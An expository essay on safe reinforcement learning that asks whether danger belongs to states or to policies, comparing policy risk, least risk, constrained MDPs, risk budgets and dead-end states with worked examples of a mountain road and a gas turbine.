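# Whether danger is a property of states or of policies in safe reinforcement learning

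## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that steers a robot or a car, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during training, after it, or both.

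Much of the work in this field aims to warn the agent before harm occurs. A warning can apply to a situation, such as driving on a mountain ledge, or to a situation combined with a way of behaving, such as driving on that ledge at high speed. The difference matters most when engineers want to reuse a warning. If the danger depends only on the ledge, one estimate should work for every driver, but if it also depends on how someone drives, the estimate may become useless when the driver changes habits.

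### States, policies and failure

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number called the reward. The probabilities P are called the dynamics. The Markov assumption is that they depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next. For a car, this includes its position, its speed, the grip of its tyres and the positions of other cars.

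A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It can fix one action for each state or give each action a probability π(a | s). The agent tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. A state's value therefore depends on the policy the agent follows from it, and so does its danger. The closest thing to a value of the state alone is V*(s), its value under the best policy, and danger has a similar counterpart.

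To define danger, we first need the failure set Φ, which contains the states that count as failure in themselves, such as a crash or a fall. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call these error states, and in their model the agent's control ends when it enters one. They also explain why failure should not just be a large negative reward. In a chemical plant, for example, the return is the yield, and it seems inappropriate to count a deadly explosion as lost yield. A penalty would also teach the agent to avoid explosions in general, but the engineer still wouldn't know how probable one is.

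"Risk" has other meanings in this literature, and *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a mapping of the published work, found no general definition. Many researchers use the word for the variance of the return or for its worst possible value, both of which differ from the probability of failure. In a small grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki examined, a policy that ran into the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that went to the goal as fast as possible.

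Harms that build up over time are also hard to represent with a failure set. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, a violation that cannot be identified from the vehicle's speed at any single moment. Adding the distance covered and the time elapsed to the state fixes this, but it creates many more states to learn about.

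### Two papers that disagree

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, asked how a robot can explore an unfamiliar environment without wrecking itself. They concluded that safety "should be defined in terms of safe policies" rather than safe states or state-action pairs. They argued from a small decision process in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, so labeling that state or state-action pair cannot distinguish the two policies.

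Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, start from the opposite intuition, that some states are riskier than others. They write that driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road is "inherently unsafe, independent of the specific policy the agent follows". They train a neural network to estimate, from the agent's past experience, how many steps separate a state from harm, and add this estimate to the agent's observation. They expect the estimate to generalise across tasks because it is tied to states and draws on many earlier policies.

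Taken literally, the two positions conflict. But the example is ambiguous, because the oncoming traffic is part of the state, so "in the wrong lane" describes many different states. A driver who overtakes on an empty straight and then pulls back in takes little risk, while one who stays out around a blind bend may well die. If a lorry is already ten metres ahead and approaching at full speed, it hardly matters who is driving. The claim of Mani and colleagues is true of some of these states and false of others.

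Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition of a safe policy also relies on a measure of states. They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the robot, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. The exploration policy affects which state the robot is in when it is recalled, but the definition requires only that a good enough return policy exist from there. If the dynamics are known, the best achievable probability of getting home depends only on that state.

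### Three meanings of "dangerous state"

A small example shows how the meanings differ. A delivery vehicle starts on road A, where it can take a detour to the goal G or a shortcut to ledge B. On B it can drive slowly and reach G for certain, or drive fast and reach G with probability 0.7 and slide C with probability 0.3. From C every action leads to the fall F. The failure set contains only F.

In the narrowest sense, a state is dangerous only if it belongs to the failure set F. This test is easy to apply but comes too late, since a vehicle sliding towards the edge does not count as in danger until it enters F. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy all constraints now from states where a given policy will keep satisfying them.

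That second idea leads to policy risk, the probability of ever reaching the failure set from s when the agent follows π. Geibel and Wysotzki's definition is

ρ^π(s) = P(s_t ∈ Φ for some t ≥ 0 | s₀ = s, π).

It equals 1 inside the failure set and 0 in a harmless end state such as G. Everywhere else it is the average of the risks of the next states, weighted by how probable the policy and the dynamics make each of them:

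ρ^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ρ^π(s′).

On ledge B, "fast" has a risk of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and "slow" has a risk of 0. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between them has a risk of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The last candidate is least risk, the lowest policy risk that any policy achieves:

ρ*(s) = min over π of ρ^π(s).

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call the same quantity V_min and also use V_max, the value for the most reckless policy. They note that in a finite decision process, a single policy always attains the minimum in every state. ρ*(s) does not depend on a particular policy because it is the minimum over all policies. Below are the values for three policies on the mountain road that take the shortcut at A and differ only in what they do on B.

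| State | In the failure set? | Risk under "slow" | Risk under "fast" | Risk under a coin flip | Least risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (road) | no | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B (ledge) | no | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (slide) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F (fall) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G (goal) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moldovan and Abbeel's argument fits states like B, the ledge. We can state the ledge's risk only by naming a driver or by taking the lowest risk any driver could achieve. That minimum is 0, but the risk may be higher with a fast driver. Mani and colleagues need states like C, which is not itself a failure but has a risk of 1 whoever drives.

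Least risk never exceeds policy risk, so the two measures err in opposite directions. An alarm built on ρ^π may go off in a state that an agent with a better policy would cross safely, while one built on ρ* will not go off at B, even though an agent with the "fast" habit falls three times in ten.

Control engineers make the same distinction for deterministic dynamics, where each action has exactly one outcome. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls a state feasible if some policy can satisfy the constraints from there forever, and calls a policy feasible in a state if that policy does so. The states in which a given policy is feasible are always a subset of the feasible states. A later tutorial, *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difference between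 these sets with a car that has to brake before an obstacle. After 50 training steps, the learned policy let the car enter states from which it went on to violate the constraint, but after 10,000 steps the same kind of run stayed safe. The brakes and the obstacle were the same throughout, so the least risk of each state was too, and only the policy had improved. The tutorial also contains cases in which the car brakes as hard as it can and still violates the constraint, because it is already too fast and too close to the obstacle. Like C, these are states from which no policy can avoid a violation.

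The vocabulary in this area is misleading, as the tutorial itself notes. *SafeAdapt* (2026), for instance, defines a safe policy in terms of states. A safe action guarantees a safe next state, and a safe policy picks safe actions wherever unsafe ones exist. If only the fall counts as a violation, "fast" on ledge B passes this test, since neither G nor C is a fall. To catch the mistake, someone has to list C as unsafe beforehand, which already requires knowing something about least risk.

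Even perfect knowledge of each state's least risk does not settle which actions to permit when some chance of failure is tolerated. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the probability of failure may be at most 0.5. The agent enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state has one fatal action and one harmless action, so both have least risk 0. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. Whether the fatal action is acceptable in one state therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other, which it never reaches on that run. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield, meaning a mechanism that overrules an agent's unsafe actions, can both enforce such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. This is a sharper form of the 2012 argument.

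### What changes when the task changes

Mani and colleagues hope that knowledge about dangerous states will carry over to a new task. "New task" can mean at least three things, because a task consists of a goal (the reward function), dynamics and a failure set, and each can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose first that only the goal changes, and the delivery company starts to pay for early arrival. An agent that used to drive slowly on B now drives fast, and its risk there rises from 0 to 0.3. The old estimate of 0 is still correct for driving slowly, but it no longer applies to this agent. The least risk of B stays at 0, because the definition of least risk does not include reward.

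Suppose instead that the dynamics change because ice forms on the ledge. The vehicle now slides with probability 0.1 when it drives slowly and 0.6 when it drives fast. The least risk of B rises from 0 to 0.1, and an estimate made in the summer is wrong for every driver. The least risk of road A stays at 0 because the vehicle can take the detour.

The definition of failure can also change while the road and the vehicle stay the same. If the authorities close the ledge, so that merely being on B counts as a violation, B's least risk rises from 0 to 1.

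In the example, G has risk 0 because the journey ends there. If a new goal lies further up the mountain, the vehicle must drive on past G and face any dangers beyond it. Changing the goal in this way also changes the dynamics, because G now leads to other states instead of ending the journey.

Research on transfer, the reuse of what an agent learned on one task for another, often isolates some of these changes. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) varies physical properties such as mass, friction and actuator strength, which are all part of the dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026) describes each task by a dynamics factor, such as friction, and a goal factor, such as a target location or speed. Safety experiments tend to change several things at once. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher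 Guidance* (2026), the two driving tasks have different reward functions, and the first also takes place in a simpler environment. Mani and colleagues transfer their estimates from a task in which the agent must press buttons in the right order to one in which it must reach a given position. Both the goal and the failure set change, since pressing a wrong button incurs a cost in the first task and the costly states are in different places in the second. When tasks differ in several ways, we cannot tell from a good or bad result alone which of the changes the estimate holds up under.

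## Risk measured for a given policy

The recursion for policy risk, ρ^π(s), comes from looking one step ahead. An agent outside the failure set fails exactly when it fails from its next state s′ onwards, and the probability of that is ρ^π(s′). Averaging over the possible next states, but not yet over the agent's actions, gives the risk of a single action:

ρ^π(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ρ^π(s′).

Averaging these numbers over the agent's choice of action gives back ρ^π(s).

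A delivery vehicle chooses the shortcut at A with probability 0.6 and drives slow or fast on ledge B with equal probability. To compute its risk, we assign 1 to the fall F and 0 to every other state, then apply the equations to all states repeatedly. After k rounds, each state's value is the probability of falling within k steps from that state. The value at the slide C rises to 1 in the first round, the value at B rises to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in the second, and the value at A rises to 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 in the third, after which the values stay the same. Starting from 0 matters if the vehicle can loop. For a vehicle that waits in a lay-by for ever, the equation is ρ = ρ, which any probability satisfies, and the correct risk is the smallest solution, 0.

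The risk of an action also depends on the policy. Taking the shortcut at A has a risk of 0.15 for this vehicle and 0.3 for one that always drives fast on B, even though both vehicles do the same thing at A.

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can learn these numbers from experience. After each step, Geibel and Wysotzki's agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards its estimate for the state that followed. But the 1 at the end of the chain enters the calculation only when the agent fails. García and Fernández object that such an agent has to visit error states repeatedly, for example by crashing a helicopter or bankrupting a company, before it can learn to avoid them.

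Geibel and Wysotzki sought the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a limit ω. Their algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the value, ρ is the risk and ξ is a weight. It starts with ξ = 0, which yields a policy of minimum risk, and raises ξ until the risk of some state exceeds ω. They tried this with ω = 0.13 on a grid of 6 × 6 squares with error states along two edges, where a move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. Every square outside the error states had a risk below the limit under the minimum-risk policy, but two of them exceeded it under the maximum-value policy. Geibel and Wysotzki call a square "safe" if its risk is below ω, so whether those two squares were safe depended on the policy.

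### Limits on expected cost

This problem belongs to a larger family, the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, the agent now incurs a cost c(s, a) at each step, and the designer wants the highest return among the policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit β:

J_C(π) = E_π[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ β.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists constraints on cumulative cost among the most popular formulations and attributes their appeal to their similarity to the ordinary value function. Cost adds up just as reward does, so researchers can reuse existing theory and algorithms.

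Policy risk is a special case of expected total cost. Geibel and Wysotzki end the episode at the first failure and assign a cost of 1 to that failure and 0 to everything else. The total cost is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability of failure. With this cost, β = 0.1 means that at most one journey in ten may end in a fall.

With other costs, the limit no longer has this meaning. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a forbidden zone, and entering the zone doesn't end the episode. An expected cost of 2 could mean two steps in the zone on every journey, or 200 steps on one journey in a hundred. The expected number of steps in the zone is still never smaller than the probability of entering it, because a journey that enters the zone spends at least one step there. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*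 (2026) uses this to turn a limit δ on the probability of failure within T steps into a cost limit. Each unsafe state adds 1 − δ/(T+1) to the total cost, each safe state subtracts δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed 0. Without discounting, any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the limit on probability. But a policy can meet the limit on probability and break the cost limit. If a vehicle enters the zone on 1% of its journeys and stays for 20 steps each time, its expected number of steps there is 0.2, which exceeds a limit of 0.1 even though its probability of entering is only 0.01.

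Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can also meet it by being careful in some situations and reckless in others. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed this when they trained agents on a simulated double pendulum with two standard algorithms that limit average cost. The agents favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but the cost varied widely between runs.

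### How discounting mixes probability and timing

So far a failure has counted the same whether it comes in two steps or two thousand. Most learning algorithms discount future costs, as they do future rewards, partly because discounting gives the recursion a unique solution. With a discount factor γ below 1, for example, the lay-by equation becomes ρ = γρ, and the only solution is 0. Geibel and Wysotzki also considered a discounted risk, because their algorithm could otherwise oscillate between policies.

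Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, work out what such an estimate means. Their algorithm, RADPO, trains a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. It also trains a network to estimate

V(s) = E_π[γ_c^τ],

where τ is the number of steps until the first cost, γ_c is the discount factor for safety, and a journey without any cost contributes 0. Equivalently, V(s) is the probability that the first cost arrives while a random clock is still running, if the clock stops with probability 1 − γ_c at each step. Simsir and colleagues point out that a small value can mean either that a violation is unlikely or that it is far off.

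On the mountain road with γ_c = 0.9, a vehicle that drives fast on B falls in two steps with probability 0.3, so its discounted value is 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243. A vehicle with failed brakes that is certain to fall, but only after 14 steps, has a value of 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229, which is lower even though the first vehicle will probably survive. Raising γ_c to 0.99 moves the point where this reversal happens from 14 steps to 122, but for any factor below 1, a certain fall that is far enough away has a lower value than the 0.3 chance of falling from B.

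This makes the discounted value a poor measure to compare with a limit on the probability of failure. It never exceeds the true risk, so it can be within the limit when the true risk is above it. Geibel and Wysotzki suggested learning with the discounted risk but checking the undiscounted risk against the limit, which requires two estimates for every state. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as before.

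Simsir and colleagues use the value as a training penalty, not as a guarantee. They subtract a multiple of it from the reward, so that the agent gets a warning before any cost arises, and they raise or lower the multiple depending on whether the actual cost of recent episodes exceeds the budget. In a navigation task called CarGoal1, replacing the first-hit estimate with an ordinary estimate of discounted cost led to lower returns and more violations. In a simulated running task, the first-hit version had the lowest cost of the variants compared, at the expense of some return. The estimate can therefore be useful for training, although it shouldn't be read as a probability.

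In practice, RADPO's estimate isn't quite for a given policy either, because its safety network trains on stored experience that includes steps taken by earlier versions of the agent. Suppose 80% of the stored drives across B were slow and the present agent always drives fast. Leaving discounting aside, the network learns a risk of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, whereas the agent's own risk is 0.3. Simsir and colleagues accept this error deliberately because old data reduces the need for new trials and preserves a record of violations that become rare as the agent improves.

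### One crossing or twenty

Moldovan and Abbeel arrived at their policy-based definition by way of exploration. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other, so no mistake is final. A crashed helicopter violates this assumption, which is why Moldovan and Abbeel demand a way home. Written out, their condition is that an outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if there is one return policy π_r such that

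E[P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T under π_r)] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the home state, T is the random time of recall, and S_T is the agent's state at that time. The expectation is over the recall time, the randomness of the outbound journey and, if the agent is unsure of the dynamics, its belief about them.

In their first counterexample, which is against labeling states or actions, the safe and unsafe policies both begin with action a in the start state S, and both use a state B. The safe policy then alternates between actions a and b and meets the condition at level 0.8. The unsafe policy repeats action c and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave.

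A planner could tell these two policies apart by banning c. But Moldovan and Abbeel conclude more broadly that safety depends on how often an agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits. This holds even when no single action distinguishes the policies. Suppose the vehicle's route includes a bridge, each crossing carries a 1% risk of collapse that no driver can avoid, and the company accepts a total risk of 10%. A policy that crosses once has a risk of 1%, while one that crosses twenty times has a risk of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Both policies do the same thing on the bridge, where the minimum risk is 1% per crossing. A rule that only permits or forbids the bridge therefore can't allow the acceptable single crossing without also allowing all twenty.

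Checking the limit afresh before each crossing doesn't help. The next crossing always adds only 1%, so an agent that considers just that crossing will always find it acceptable and will continue well past the tenth, after which the total risk exceeds 10%. Policy risk accounts for the total only if π includes the whole plan. For an agent that intends to cross twenty times, the risk is 18% before the first crossing and 1% before the last.

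### Adding the risk budget to the state

One reply is that the number of past crossings belongs in the state if it matters. If the state is "at the bridge, after k crossings", the company can allow a crossing for k up to 9 and forbid it from k = 10 on. Ten crossings carry a risk of 9.6% and eleven carry 10.5%, so this label separates the two policies correctly.

A more flexible version stores the remaining risk budget b, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. A crossing uses up 0.01 immediately, and whatever budget b′ remains on the far side matters only if the vehicle gets there, so b = 0.01 + 0.99b′. Solving for the new budget gives

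b′ = (b − 0.01) / 0.99.

The budget starts at 0.10 and falls to 0.091 after one crossing and to 0.005 after ten, which is too little for another. The rule "cross only if b is at least 0.01" also still works if the limit changes, since a stricter company starts with a smaller b. A rule based on the number of crossings would need a new cut-off.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) explains that a policy that limits the probability of failure over a whole journey generally has to depend on the journey's history. It adds variables to the state that record the part of that history the policy needs. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead adds the remaining risk threshold, which is much like b. In both cases, an optimal policy can then act on the enlarged state alone. So I think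 the reply succeeds against the bridge example, at least when the agent knows the dynamics.

The enlarged state still depends on the policy, because it combines a description of the environment with a summary of what the agent has planned. In the 2015 formulation, the agent chooses an action together with the thresholds that will apply in the next states. In Heck and colleagues' example of two equally likely states and a limit of 0.5, the agent can give either state a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 0. The enlarged state then determines whether the fatal action is acceptable, but its threshold was set by an earlier decision of the policy, and a different policy could have brought the agent to the same place with a different threshold.

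In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues track the remaining budget with a variable z, which they add to the observation. It starts at the budget d, and in their experiments each step reduces it by the cost incurred. Once z falls below 0, the agent receives a large penalty in place of the normal task cost. An engineer can make these changes in a wrapper around a simulated environment, without altering the learning algorithm. In a pendulum swing-up task, three algorithms trained this way kept every test run within the budget, while methods that limit average cost produced some runs that exceeded it.

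They also removed z from the observation while keeping the penalty. In the double pendulum task, the agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse. In the swing-up task, removing z made little difference, because every run began in nearly the same position and so had used about the same amount of budget at any given time. This is good evidence that agents need z when their histories differ.

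Unlike b in the bridge example, the budget in *Sauté RL* decreases by costs that have actually occurred, and the limit must hold with probability 1. A vehicle that crosses safely incurs no cost, so its budget stays full however often it crosses. If the collapse alone costs more than the budget, the requirement rules out even a single crossing, since no driver can reduce the 1% chance of collapse to 0. To get the intended result, an engineer would have to subtract 0.01 from a budget of 0.10 for every crossing. This allows ten crossings, but the engineer must know the risk of each in advance.

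Enlarging the state also requires more computation. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose accumulated cost must never exceed a budget. They prove that a policy that ignores the accumulated cost can be arbitrarily far from the best, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Adding the accumulated cost to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one without constraints, but the new problem may be enormous because the agent needs a separate state for every total it could have reached. If all costs are whole hundredths and the budget is 0.10, there are eleven totals. If costs can have many decimal places, each combination of past choices may produce a different total, so n choices between two roads can produce up to 2ⁿ totals.

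McMahan and Zhu show that this difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the method. The problem contains the knapsack problem, which is picking the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, so it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. Exact solutions remain practical when costs have few digits, and efficient approximations exist if the agent may overrun the budget slightly and individual costs are not too large. Sootla and colleagues also list the growing state as a limitation of their method, as well as its failure to prevent violations during training.

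### When the dynamics are uncertain

Both the count and the budget depend on knowing how risky each step is, which is often not possible during exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel's other two counterexamples concern cases where the risk is unknown.

In one example, a robot considers leaving its start state for a state B. It knows there is a way back, but thinks it equally likely that the way leads through U or through L. In each of these two possible worlds, some policy brings the robot home for certain, so the lowest risk of B is 0 in both, and the average of these lowest risks is also 0. But the robot has to pick a route without knowing which world it is in. If a wrong turn is final, any choice strands it with probability 0.5, so that is the lowest average risk it can achieve. This is why the definition requires one return policy for all the worlds the robot considers possible.

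A risk budget doesn't protect the robot here. The robot has used none of the budget when it sets out, and if we count the step to B as the least risk in either world, the step adds 0. The danger comes from something the robot doesn't know, and the total risk counted so far contains no information about that.

Averaging the two worlds into one set of dynamics and computing the risk there can make an unsafe policy look safe, as the remaining counterexample shows. In a simpler case of the same error, action a takes the robot home at once in one world and leaves it where it is in the other. A robot that keeps repeating a gets home with probability 0.5, because in the second world a never works. In the averaged dynamics, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so the robot gets home within ten attempts with probability 0.999.

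The state could include the robot's belief about the dynamics, but then a safety label can change while the terrain stays the same. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, a robot can descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time. Their exploration algorithm at first classified a move as unsafe because there was no known way back, then classified the same move as safe after the robot had seen more of the map.

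Beliefs also make the problem much harder to solve. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They translate a logical formula into a map where the way home has one stage for each clause. At each stage, the robot must pick a state that represents one of the clause's terms, and it can leave that state only if the term is true. The robot considers every assignment of true and false equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home only if at least one assignment satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard. The proof relies on uncertainty that links distant places, since the same variable can open or block several states. With known dynamics, standard methods can efficiently find the best way home from each state and then solve the constrained Markov decision process that remains.

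Moldovan and Abbeel's practical algorithm keeps this two-part scheme. It uses the averaged dynamics but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. They prove that the resulting estimate never overstates the chance of getting home, but it can understate it. In one grid world, the estimated probability of failure was twice the true value.

They then simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data, and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell. The reduction was 7,680 on their scale at a safety level of 0.98, and 35,975 at 0.70. Without a safety constraint it was only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. When they imposed the 0.98 limit on the averaged dynamics without the penalty, the rover did as badly as it had with no limit.

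## States from which failure cannot be prevented

A better policy lowers the risk in many states, but in state C, the slide on the mountain road, every policy ends in a fall. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and control theory have different names for states like C. These names mean nearly the same thing when the dynamics are deterministic, but not when chance or other agents are involved.

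*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) is about how an agent can explore an industrial plant without damaging it. The paper calls a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. A state is critical if it isn't supercritical but has an action that may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. On the mountain road, C is supercritical, ledge B is critical because driving fast may lead to C, and road A is safe.

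*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which every trajectory reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1. The paper assumes that the agent receives a signal when it enters the undesired terminal state, but the agent receives none when it enters a dead end, which may happen many steps earlier. Under the 2019 definition, a terminal state is undesired if it prevents the agent from achieving the maximum return, so changing the reward function can create dead ends even if the road stays the same. If the delivery company moves its depot away from G and journeys still end at G, every state that leads only to G becomes a dead end, although nobody falls.

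*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) searches hospital records for dead ends and defines them without this dependence on the goal. A dead end is a state from which a negative outcome, such as the patient's death, occurs with probability 1 whatever the treatment, so its least risk is 1.

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gave that name to states from which a robot eventually collides with something no matter what trajectory it follows. Viability theory is the mathematics of keeping a system within limits. *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Holderian case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre) defines the viability kernel as the largest closed set of permitted states from which at least one trajectory stays permitted forever. States outside the kernel are unviable. If the only constraint is to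 avoid collisions, the kernel contains exactly the states that are not inevitable collision states (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2015, *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*).

Control engineers also work backwards from the failure set to find the backward reachable tube, which consists of the failure set and all states from which failure is inevitable. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) found inevitable collision states by growing the obstacles in the state space.

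When the dynamics are deterministic, all these definitions differ only in whether they include the failed states themselves. A given sequence of actions from a state either leads to failure or doesn't, so the state's minimum risk is 0 or 1, and "no policy can guarantee safety" means the same as "every policy fails". The backward reachable tube includes the failed states, while Fatemi, Killian and colleagues keep dead ends separate from them.

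Such states often arise because a system can't stop at once. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres from twice that speed. *The region of inevitable collision* describes how the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. For driftless systems, which stay still unless a control input moves them, the region is no larger than the obstacles.

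### Trapped but not doomed

In automated planning, "dead end" has another meaning. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) uses it for a state from which the probability of reaching the goal is 0 under every policy. One of the paper's examples is a lethal accident on Mount Everest. In another, someone flying to a concert misses a connection and can no longer get there, but loses only the price of the ticket.

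A car that can't reverse out of a blind alley is at a planning dead end if its destination is elsewhere. As *The region of inevitable collision* explains, the car will hit something if it keeps moving, but it can stop and stay where it is, so it is trapped rather than in the region of inevitable collision. Its least risk is therefore 0. If the destination is in the alley instead, the car is no longer at a planning dead end, but its least risk is still 0. Planning dead ends depend on the goal by definition, so they are unsuitable as a measure of danger that should stay the same when the goal changes.

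In planning, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) also distinguishes between a dead end for one policy, where that policy never reaches the goal, and a dead end for all policies, where none does. It calls a state an attention state if at least one policy never reaches the goal from it. A working vehicle in a lay-by is in an attention state because it could wait there for ever, but it is not at a dead end for all policies because it could also drive on to the goal.

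### A turbine that still earns a high reward

Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on BurnSim, a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The state consists of the fuel f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the agent can decrease the fuel by 0.05, keep it or increase it by 0.05, as long as it stays in range. The new fuel f′ then determines the new humming and the reward:

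h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

A transition is fatal if r is below −1. Solving for h′ gives an upper limit on the humming of f′/5 + 5√(1 + 4f′²), which is 7.17 at fuel 0.5 and 11.38 at full fuel. Existing humming grows at every step when fuel is above 0.5, because the factor 2f′ is then greater than 1, and shrinks when fuel is below 0.5.

The reward formula gives 3.11 for a turbine at fuel 0.9 with humming 2, far above the fatal threshold. With humming 0.5, the reward is only slightly higher, at 3.24. The table below shows how the humming develops.

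| Step | From humming 2, always "decrease" | From humming 0.5, always "decrease" | From humming 0.5, always "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5.44 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 8.16 | 2.04 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 11.42 (fatal) | 2.86 | 5.25 |
| 5 | | 3.71 | 9.45 |
| 6 | | 4.46 | 17.01 (fatal) |

When the humming starts at 2, the turbine is in danger because of its state, and no policy can prevent failure. "Decrease" gives the lowest possible fuel at every step, and the next humming increases with both the fuel and the present humming, so the humming is at least 11.42 after four steps whatever the operator chooses. This is above the limit at every fuel level. When the humming starts at 0.5, the turbine is in danger only if its operator follows a bad policy. With "decrease", the humming peaks at about 4.9 and then falls, while "keep" destroys the turbine.

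The boundary at fuel 0.9 can be calculated exactly. To stop the humming from growing, the operator must lower the fuel to 0.5, passing through seven levels from 0.85 to 0.55. These levels multiply the humming by 1.7 × 1.6 × … × 1.1, or about 9.8. The result must not exceed 7.17, so the humming can start at no more than 7.17/9.8, or 0.73. A single "keep" from humming 0.5 raises it to 0.9, which is above that limit, although the fatal transition under continued "keep" comes five steps later.

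### Exploring with one escape policy

Hans and colleagues didn't give their agent this boundary. The agent had a backup policy for returning the turbine to safe, familiar states, and a safety function that estimated the lowest single reward the agent would receive if it took an action and then followed the backup policy. It explored outwards from the starting state in stages, trying only actions that this estimate classed as safe.

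The definition of a supercritical state covers all policies, but this test uses only one. Because least risk never exceeds policy risk, a test with accurate estimates can err only by being too cautious, making the agent avoid a state from which another policy could have prevented failure.

In one experiment the backup policy was a simple rule that increased the fuel at 0.4 or below and decreased it otherwise. In another, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher, using an altered version of the usual value equation:

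Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)].

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. The equation gives the lowest reward still to come, assuming the best later actions, rather than the sum of rewards. The outer minimum is taken over every possible next state, however improbable, because a guarantee must hold for all of them.

In both experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. It explored less in the second, because the learned backup policy was less safe and the agent rejected some actions too early. The turbine's physics was the same in both, so the difference came entirely from the backup policy.

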